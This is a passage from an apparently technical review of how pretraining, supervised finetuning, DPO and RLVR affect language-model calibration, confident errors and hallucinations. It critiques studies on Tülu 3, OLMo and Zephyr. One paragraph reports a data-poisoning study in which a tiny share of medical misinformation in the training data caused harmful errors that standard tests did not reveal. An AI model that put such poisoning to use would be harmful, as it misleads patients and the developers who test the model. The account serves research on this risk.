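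| Checkpoint | Right at 95% or more | Wrong at 95% or more | Wrong, as a share of answers at 95% or more | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of the answer. An entropy of 3.63 is equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 to about seven. The model therefore concentrates its probability on fewer first tokens after each stage.

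Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, from 63 to 852, but confident correct answers also rose at every stage. A model that had only learned more facts would show both increases. If the finished model had kept the base model's 4% error rate among its confident answers, it would have made confident errors on about 1.2% of the questions. It made them on 3.83%, so its high confidence was a less reliable sign that an answer was right than the base model's had been.

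SFT caused the largest proportional increase in confident errors, multiplying them by four, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. But DPO added the most errors, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. Huang and colleagues attribute the DPO increase to an objective that keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

The 95% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. A three-token answer meets it if each token has a probability of 95%, but the whole answer then has a probability of only 0.95³, or about 86%. A 13% error rate among answers that meet the threshold therefore doesn't prove overconfidence by itself. The rise from 4% to 13% is better evidence, because the answers stayed short throughout, averaging 2.5 to 3.5 tokens.

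### The test without a chat template

Huang and colleagues removed the chat templates from three finished instruction-tuned models to see how much of the effect came from formatting. The table shows the number of confident errors on the same 22,267 questions.

| Model | Base model | Tuned model, chat template | Tuned model, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
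| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. The researchers conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence, but the counts support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. Removing the template eliminated 529 of Llama's 619 additional errors and about two-thirds of Qwen's. Only Mistral still had about half of its additional errors.

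The test also changed more than the template. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but its appendix shows that the base models also received an instruction to answer with only a name and two worked examples. The tuned models received just "Q:", the question and "A:". The missing examples could explain some of the remaining difference between the models. A cleaner test would give both models the same examples.

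The experiment also used finished models from companies, so it doesn't show how much the template contributed at each Tülu 3 stage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used matching plain prompts, so their results are stronger evidence that post-training itself harms the calibration of token probabilities.

### Why Zephyr seems to become more cautious

In the Zephyr sequence, confident errors and confident correct answers both fell sharply after SFT. Confident errors fell from 186 in the Mistral base model to 13, then jumped to 655 after DPO. On their own, these error counts seem to contradict the Tülu 3 result, but confident correct answers also fell after SFT, from 12.96% of questions to 0.36%.

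Answer length probably explains this. The base model's answers averaged about 3 tokens, while the SFT model wrote sentences of roughly 10 to 12, and the extra words lowered the average probability below 95%. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

The jump after DPO is just as hard to interpret. Zephyr's answers became even longer, about 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, but far more of them reached 95%. The model must therefore have become more confident in its wording as well as its facts, so the fiftyfold increase in confident errors can't be used to estimate how much DPO increased its confidence in false claims.

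The researchers prefer first-token entropy for this comparison because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. It fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But if a model starts nearly every reply with "The", its first-token entropy will be low even when its probability is spread across many different answers. First-token entropy is more informative for Tülu 3, whose short answers usually begin with the name. For Zephyr, it would be better to find the name in each sentence and measure the probability of those tokens alone.

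### Which of the results survive

*The Alignment Paradox* reports contradictory accuracy figures. In its main comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after tuning. In its breakdown by dataset, the same model improves from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. The test consists only of these two datasets, so the base model's overall accuracy can't be above 48.6%. The other models that appear in both places show the same reversal. The figures therefore don't establish whether tuning made the models more or less accurate.

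The number of confident errors by the Llama 3.1 8B base model also varies: it is 38 in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the Tülu 3 sequence. Starting from 23 would make the fourteenfold increase 37-fold, so the exact multiple means little. The error rate among confident answers is more robust. In all three sets of figures, fewer than 5% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 13% for the finished Tülu 3 model.

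Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the increase. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from five finished models and judged 493 to be real factual mistakes. The paper grades every response as right or wrong, with no category for "I don't know", but this check suggests that few of the confident errors were refusals. However, the annotators didn't check the intermediate Tülu 3 checkpoints.

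The study found that, along one sequence of 8-billion-parameter models, token confidence rose at each stage and became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in today's much larger models, and it can't separate the effect of each training objective from that of its data.

### A second study, on OLMo 2

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration across the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on TriviaQA, using three kinds of confidence. The last row uses semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups.

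| ECE, by source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The first row shows the same trend as the Tülu 3 result, with token probabilities becoming less well calibrated after each stage. This comparison used a different model family, and a language model graded the answers, rather than matching them against a list of accepted names. The other two rows show the opposite trend, so a developer who relied on stated confidence would conclude that DPO and RLVR had improved the model.

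The lower ECE in these rows may not help a user spot wrong answers, and the results from Ghosh and colleagues had the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that agreement between samples barely distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones in two instruction-tuned models, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. Measuring resolution or AUROC at each OLMo 2 stage would show whether stated confidence had become more informative.

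As a control, Tan and colleagues also had the base model calculate the probability of every token in the finished OLMo 2 model's answers. The answers and their accuracy stayed the same, but ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. The poor calibration therefore came from the probabilities that the finished model gave its answers, rather than from a change in the answers. The base model was still poorly calibrated on the harder questions of Natural Questions, where the same method reduced ECE only from 0.44 to 0.23.

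A sequence of checkpoints can also show whether a model gets better at judging evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well OLMo 3 checkpoints distinguished good sources from bad ones. Sensitivity to incoherent methods fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 after two rounds of RLVR. But sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed near zero, ending at 0.06.

### The added effect of a stage

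Subtracting the SFT result from the DPO result gives the effect of adding DPO to a model that has already gone through SFT. This may differ from the effect of DPO on a base model, since SFT changes which answers the model is likely to write and how much further its confidence can rise. To measure the effect on a base model, a developer would have to train one with DPO alone and compare it with the original.

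Clay and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base, SFT and DPO checkpoints with random rewards and found that the effect depended on both the starting checkpoint and the prompts. On a broad set of prompts, the training eventually made the models' output more random, but this happened later in the SFT checkpoint than in the base model, and later still in the DPO checkpoint. When the researchers used only 100 mathematics prompts on the SFT checkpoint, its entropy fell slightly, meaning the model became more certain, while its score on a school mathematics test dropped from 86% to about 32%.

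Huang and Cai found a similar dependence on earlier training when they tried to predict which questions a finished model would give in on under pressure from a user. For Tülu 3 8B, they first accounted for the model's answers without pressure. Its DPO checkpoint's responses under pressure then removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while those of a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. The base model's responses generally predicted poorly too, except for five OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, where they removed between 33% and 94% of the error on a similar measure.

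The apparent effect of a stage can even reverse depending on which stages came before it. SFT increased confident errors when it followed pretraining in Tülu 3, but Xie and colleagues found that it improved calibration in a Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The SFT data also differed, so order alone may not explain the contrast. To decide whether to add, remove or move a stage, a developer needs to train versions with and without the change from the same checkpoint, using the same data wherever the objectives allow.

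## Pretraining: calibrated guesses and copied falsehoods

Pretraining never checks whether a sentence is true, but base models are often well calibrated because the training loss penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. They also state many falsehoods. Some are guesses about facts the model never learned, and others are mistakes copied from its training text.

### Why the training loss favours 60/40

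Pretraining scores a model with the cross-entropy loss. For each token of real text, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.11 for a token given 90% probability and 2.30 for one given 10%. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible.

Suppose that 60% of the texts about the village church date it to the 1820s (answer A) and 40% to the 1840s (answer B). If the model gives A the probability *q* and B the rest, its average loss at that point in the text is:

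Loss = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln (1 − *q*)

| Probability for A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.696 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 99% | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 60%. Moving from 60% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.5 on every text that says A but raises it by about 3.7 on every text that says B.

The same reasoning applies to a church that the model has never read about, because the model has seen many passages with similar clues. If the answer that the clues favoured came next in 60% of those passages, giving that answer a probability of 60% produces the lowest loss across them.

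Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. They divide all possible texts into two groups, according to whether the model assigns them a probability above or below some threshold. They then compare how often the model's output falls in the high-probability group with how often real text does. The difference between these two frequencies, δ, measures miscalibration. If δ isn't zero, multiplying all the high probabilities by a factor slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss. Training is a search for improvements of this kind, so δ should end up small.

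A small δ is a weak requirement because δ measures calibration at a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, so calibration at this stage is little evidence of how much a model has learned.

### Early evidence that models know what they know

The best-known early test is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Each answer in these formats is a single token, so a model that predicts tokens with the right probabilities is also calibrated about its answers. OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4 before its reinforcement learning, in a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

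Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open-ended questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. These estimates were informative, and they improved when the models were first shown several of their own attempts at the question. In another experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether their answer would be correct. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones.

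In these results, a model "knows" how reliable its answer is only in the sense that it contains that information and a researcher can extract it with the right prompt. Pretraining doesn't make the model state that information unprompted, so a base model can give A a probability of 60% and then write, without qualification, "The church dates from the 1820s."

### From tokens to meanings

Most answers are longer than one token, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Even if the model's token probabilities are calibrated, the total probability it assigns to Paris across all such wordings may not be.

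Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured this directly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They showed each model five worked examples, asked a question and sampled 50 responses. For most questions, a second model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same. For maths problems with a clear final answer, a program extracted that answer instead. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

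Their explanation starts from a model that is miscalibrated in this sense, such as one that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. This model could reduce its loss with a simple rule: whenever its confidence in the leading answer is 70%, lower the probability of every wording of that answer until the total is 60%. With only two possible answers, this reduces the loss from 0.696 to 0.673, as shown in the table above. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They then assume that pretraining makes any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

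It isn't always easy for a model to make every Paris answer less likely, because it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording is set. To do that, it must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed, but not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when a model can predict from the question alone how often it would answer Paris, Rome or Berlin.

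Only part of this argument is proved. It is a theorem that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available, but the claim that pretraining finds every easy improvement is a plausible assumption. The argument also links a model's ability to predict its own answers to its ability to make the correction. The paper proves only a weaker version of this link, that a small added circuit could make the correction.

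### Which models were calibrated

The paper tests the theory's predictions in more than 650 experiments. The models came from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and ranged from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought).

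| Model and style of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident on maths |
| Instruction-tuned, any style | No guarantee | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones. A small model can be well calibrated while knowing few answers, because it scatters its 50 responses widely, so its confidence and accuracy are both low. Kadavath and others had found that calibration improves with size on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for base models when they grouped answers to open-ended questions by meaning.

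Chain of thought breaks the condition because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard problem until it has worked through it. The resulting underconfidence is partly due to how the test is scored. If 25 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, confidence is only 50% even though the most common answer is right. This happened on almost every school maths question.

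The researchers also tested the condition itself by adding a small set of trainable parameters to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained these parameters to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to a GSM8K question from the question alone. The models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated. This is the strongest evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it comes from one model family and one dataset.

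It is harder to draw conclusions from the results for instruction-tuned models, because tuning changes the data as well as the objective. Under the theory, a model can be calibrated after SFT, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but the theory does not guarantee calibration after preference optimisation or RLVR.

Base models are well calibrated only on their own sampled answers to questions that resemble their training text. The OLMo 2 base model, for example, was poorly calibrated when Tan and colleagues had it score the finished model's answers to harder questions.

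### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A user normally sees only one response. When a calibrated base model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, it writes A in six conversations out of ten and B in the other four. Across many such questions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always wrote A. Both answers may also sound equally certain, because the model imitates writers who seldom mention that other sources disagree.

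The effect is much stronger when the model has no evidence. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. The model gets the lowest loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.27%. It is then perfectly calibrated, since each date is right about 0.27% of the time, but whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong. It will write "I don't know" only as often as similar texts contain it, and texts that mention a birthday usually give the date.

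Plausible false statements of this kind are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show when they are unavoidable by comparing the task of writing a true statement with that of recognising one, which seems easier. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. Any language model can be used to classify these statements by counting a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

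A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output:

- It may give a false date more than 1/364. It will then write that date at least this often. In the test, each false date has a weight of only 1/728, because the 364 of them share half the marks. The rate of false output from this source is therefore at least twice the error on the test.
- It may give a true date less than 1/364. In a calibrated model, the low-probability statements together have the same total probability as they do in real text. The probability missing from the true date must therefore be on other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false.

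Adding up the two cases gives the theorem:

Rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid responses ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

For an unseen birthday, the model's error rate on the test is at least 50%. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364. If δ is zero, the model's output must be false at least 99% of the time.

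### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a rate for a whole subject, we need to know how often questions concern facts the model has never seen. We can estimate this from the training text with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind so far is roughly the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 200 of them are the only one of their species so far, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

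Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It will get nearly all of those wrong, so its error rate should be at least about 20%. The facts that appear once, or singletons, are used only to estimate the share of questions about unseen birthdays. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons wrong, since it may have memorised them.

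The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts several corrections from the singleton rate. *N* is the number of training examples:

Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples. For one million examples, it is only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate would hardly exceed the singleton rate. So missing facts force errors on roughly 20% of questions, and any errors beyond that have other causes.

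*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) used controlled simulations to test how false output varies with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. False output was close to zero when that share was near zero, and rose roughly in proportion to it.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes an idealised world in which all the training text is true, each fact has a single wording, each question comes up as often as it did in training, and the answers are random, so nothing else about a person hints at their birthday. Relaxing the first two assumptions should only add errors. The third matters more to users, because someone who asks mainly about celebrities will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, while someone who asks about local councillors will see more.

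The assumption of random answers has drawn the most criticism. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier version of the theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model could almost never state a new truth. In science, however, some untested ideas are clearly more promising than others, so they add a "frontier" of plausible candidates to the theory. If each candidate has a 60% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, three new truths for every two falsehoods. The church's date may be a similar case, since a model might infer it from the architecture even if no text mentions it. The bound therefore applies better to birthdays than to facts that a model can infer.

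*Paper close reading*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the preprint's opening pages, doubts that purely random facts are the main reason for hallucinations. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that publications tend to appear many times online, on personal pages, in CVs and in reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, which is awkward for the theory. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

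Work on limited memory supports that suggestion. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, model a learner that must store every fact it has seen in a fixed number of bits. Its errors come from two separate sources, facts it never saw and facts it stored only approximately. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that with too little memory, the best strategy under the training loss is to give high confidence to some false statements as well as to the true ones, so a user can't spot these errors by looking for low confidence. The result holds even with perfect data and optimal training.

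Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. A question-answering database that replied "I don't know" to any question it didn't cover would make no errors, but it would be poorly calibrated, with a large δ. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same assumption about unseen statements, any model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

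"Calibration" in these theorems means that a model's output has the same statistics as its training text, which is different from stating confidence accurately. Suppose 60% of sources in the text date an event to the 1820s and 40% to the 1840s. A finished model that always answers "probably the 1820s, I'm about 60% sure" no longer matches the text's statistics, but its stated confidence is right. Kalai and colleagues mean the first sense when they write that aligned models should be "poorly calibrated". Under these theorems, a developer does not have to choose between fewer falsehoods and accurate statements of confidence.

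### Copied falsehoods and TruthfulQA

All of this assumes that the training text is true. Real text contains popular misconceptions, and a model that predicts it well will repeat them. Declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help in such cases, because the model's confidence is high. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination (2025)* argues, in reply to Kalai and colleagues, that abstention can't correct errors that come from a wrong picture of the world.

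The classic demonstration is TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of false beliefs, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people would say arthritis, and a model trained on what people write may say the same. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for humans.

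The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tests. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models being better at imitating text, including its mistakes. The researchers had dropped many questions that the largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly, which exaggerated the effect for GPT-3. But the same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which the researchers had not used to select questions.

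The trend has not held for every later model. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the base model did slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which post-training reduced misconceptions and conspiracy theories. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public for five years, so they may be in a current model's training data. The benchmark is now more useful for explaining how imitation produces falsehoods than for ranking models.

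The calibration results may not extend to TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated on it, since its questions aren't a typical sample of text. A weather forecaster may be well calibrated over a year and still do badly on a list of days chosen because the forecast was wrong. Similarly, a model can be calibrated on trivia as a whole and confidently wrong about what happens when you crack your knuckles.

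Copied falsehoods also help explain why a model can give the same wrong answer across samples. A model that guesses a birthday will usually give a different date when asked again, but it will tend to repeat a misconception it learned in pretraining.

### Filtering, repetition and source labels

Developers can influence both kinds of error through their choice of training data, most obviously by filtering out false text. Even small amounts of it can matter. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests wouldn't have noticed the problem.

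Filtering the training data can't remove guesses, since the theorem of Kalai and colleagues already assumes error-free data. It may still help with memory, since *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts (2026)* cites evidence that pruning the data lets a model make better use of its limited capacity for facts. But if a developer prunes rare facts so that the model stores common ones more reliably, there will be more questions the model can't answer. The singleton rate of the training data would fall, but users would still ask about the missing facts.

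Repetition affects the singleton rate more directly. Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of their small corpus, and in some cases halved the rate of false output. As the theory predicts, calibration got worse, because the model put more probability on statements it had seen and less on new ones. The drop in false output may justify the worse calibration in a model that has to recall known facts.

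Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a developer who removes every source of guessing will also remove some correct new ideas. They trained open-weight models on data with different shares of facts that appeared only once, then asked for chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a result published after the models' knowledge ended. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts consistently made more correct discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. The models had already been pretrained, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

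Another approach is to keep unreliable text but label it with its source. Suppose encyclopedias date the church to the 1820s and hobby websites date it to the 1840s. A model trained without labels learns a mixture of the two, while a model trained with labels minimizes its loss by learning a separate distribution for each kind of source. A user can then ask for the encyclopedia's version.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put web addresses in front of the training documents, then left them out in a final phase. When they added an invented quiz-site address to the prompt, the models answered common-knowledge questions better. But the address selects a style of source, and the model will copy whatever errors are common in that kind of source. There is less evidence on whether source labels like these reduce falsehoods than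 on whether they make training more efficient.

### Does matching the text track the truth?

Base models are quite well calibrated on ordinary questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found this by comparing the models' confidence with answer keys rather than with how often each answer appears in text. People mostly write what they believe, and they are mostly right about subjects such as trivia and school maths. A model that learns from their writing will therefore change its answers when the evidence changes, provided that the writers noticed the change.

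Matching the training text stops being a good guide to the truth when the frequency of a claim no longer reflects the evidence for it. Suppose ten historians have each published an article independently dating the church, six to the 1820s and four to the 1840s. Then 90 websites rewrite one of the articles that give the 1840s. The rewrites add no evidence, but 94 of the 100 texts now give the 1840s, and the loss is lowest when the model assigns that date a probability of 94%. A reader trying to date the church would count the copied article only once. Developers routinely delete near-identical documents, which helps with exact copies but less with rewritten ones.

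The theory of missing facts can't express this difference. Das and Srivastava explain that a "fact" in the original framework is any statement the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, only when it writes something Wikipedia wouldn't contain. If Wikipedia has the wrong date for the church, repeating it counts as correct.

Approval plays no direct part in the objective, because no listener or rater scores the output. A base model may still agree with a speaker who mentions the 1840s, since conversations in its training text often continue that way, but it would be imitating people who seek approval. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that language models are indifferent to truth is strongest here, because the objective doesn't take truth into account. The outputs are still related to what the model represents. Over many samples,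 a base model gives A and B in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, so a user could recover the 60/40 split. A single answer is a flat statement, and in four conversations out of ten it is the answer to which the model assigns the lower probability. Output frequencies can't show whether the model also represents truth separately from what people tend to write, because that is a question about its activations.

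## Supervised finetuning: learning from example answers

SFT keeps the next-token loss of pretraining but changes whose writing the model learns to imitate. Pretraining text comes from millions of writers who disagree with one another, while SFT examples usually come from a much smaller group of human annotators or from a stronger model, and their answers tend to be correct and firmly stated. Whether training on these answers makes a model more or less reliable depends largely on how they relate to what the model learned in pretraining.

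### Copying writers who know more than the model

Suppose annotators answer questions about when a hundred village churches were built, looking up each date in the parish records. For each church, the model can tell only that the 1820s are 60% likely and the 1840s 40% likely. The annotators write "The church dates from the 1820s" for sixty of them and "The church dates from the 1840s" for the other forty. Since the model can't tell the two groups apart, it minimizes its loss by giving the 1820s a probability of 60%, just as in pretraining. But all hundred answers state the date without hedging, so it also minimizes its loss by never hedging. Its uncertainty then appears only in its token probabilities, not in the wording of its answers.

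Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) gave an early version of this argument. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. A demonstrator who knows more than the model will ask fewer questions than the model should. A model that copies this demonstrator in effect guesses the information it lacks, then acts as confidently as if it had looked it up, and nothing in the output shows that it guessed. Conversely, a model that copies people who know less than it does will seem more ignorant than it is.

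The church example gives reason to expect overconfident wording, but not overconfident token probabilities. Yet Huang and colleagues found that confident errors, as measured by token probabilities, quadrupled after SFT in the Tülu 3 sequence. One possible reason is that developers often train on the same examples several times. The model can then memorise each church's date and minimise its loss by giving that date a probability of 100%. If it also puts nearly all its probability on one date for churches it has never seen, it will be overconfident.

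### Facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They finetuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is located. To find out which questions the model could already answer correctly, they asked each one with ten sets of worked examples, and each time collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts fell into this category. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the finetuned models on other questions.

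The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy fell to 38.8% by the time the model had learned all the examples. Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed the peak but prevented most of the later decline.

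Across all the training runs, a simple formula described the results well:

Test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

By this formula, when unknown facts make up half the data, learning them lowers accuracy by about four points, close to the decline in the run above. On questions about seven types of fact left out of training, learning known examples still raised accuracy and learning unknown ones still lowered it, though each effect was less than half as large.

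The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. With training stopped at the best point, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had always got right. After full training, it answered only 55.8% of them correctly. Surprisingly, the best training set consisted of facts that the base model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on these facts gave a peak accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts the base model always got right. It apparently taught the model to make better use of facts it knew only weakly.

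Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, which is now several generations old. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts that the base model had always got right. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on these facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

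### Overwritten facts and learned guessing

These results have at least two possible explanations. SFT on unknown facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, as in the church example, or the new facts might overwrite old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had never heard of any of these places, so if the damage came from learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have done equal harm.

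Training on a million places with name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million places labeled with codes lowered it by at most 4. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, the researchers mixed codes into the names to create four levels of resemblance to real names. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. The finding also counts against a simple shortage of storage as the explanation, since a million codes should use up space too.

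The proposed explanation is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so when training teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the same change to its parameters also makes "Greece" a slightly more likely answer for Milan. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, this side effect is proportional to the overlap between the representations of the two names.

This is good evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't rule out that they also learn to guess. The test questions covered only facts that the base model had always got right, so they could show whether the model had lost knowledge, but not whether it had become more likely to guess about things it had never known.

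Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence on guessing. They used ordinary instruction data, in which a single answer may contain a dozen factual claims. For each claim, they asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five related questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted the claim as known if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it. About 79% of the claims were known by this test. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of known claims in the other 1,777 answers. They asked the model trained on each set for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

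| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet one refused 214 times and another only 4. When the remaining training answers contained only known claims, the refusals separated what the model knew from what it didn't. Adding unknown claims to those answers gave the model examples of answering without knowledge, which it seems to have followed, as expected from the church example. However, the answers in the first set also contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with 13.8 and 12.6), which weakens the comparison, and the results come from one small model.

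The two mechanisms need different remedies. To limit forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot, a method they call self-distillation. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. They also tried updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. That version learned about 1% of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones, which suits a developer who wants to change only the format of the model's answers.

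The penalty also helped on ordinary instruction data, though standard SFT did less harm there. After standard SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the model scored 2.6 points below the base model on known facts and 7.4 points below its own peak during training. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the base model.

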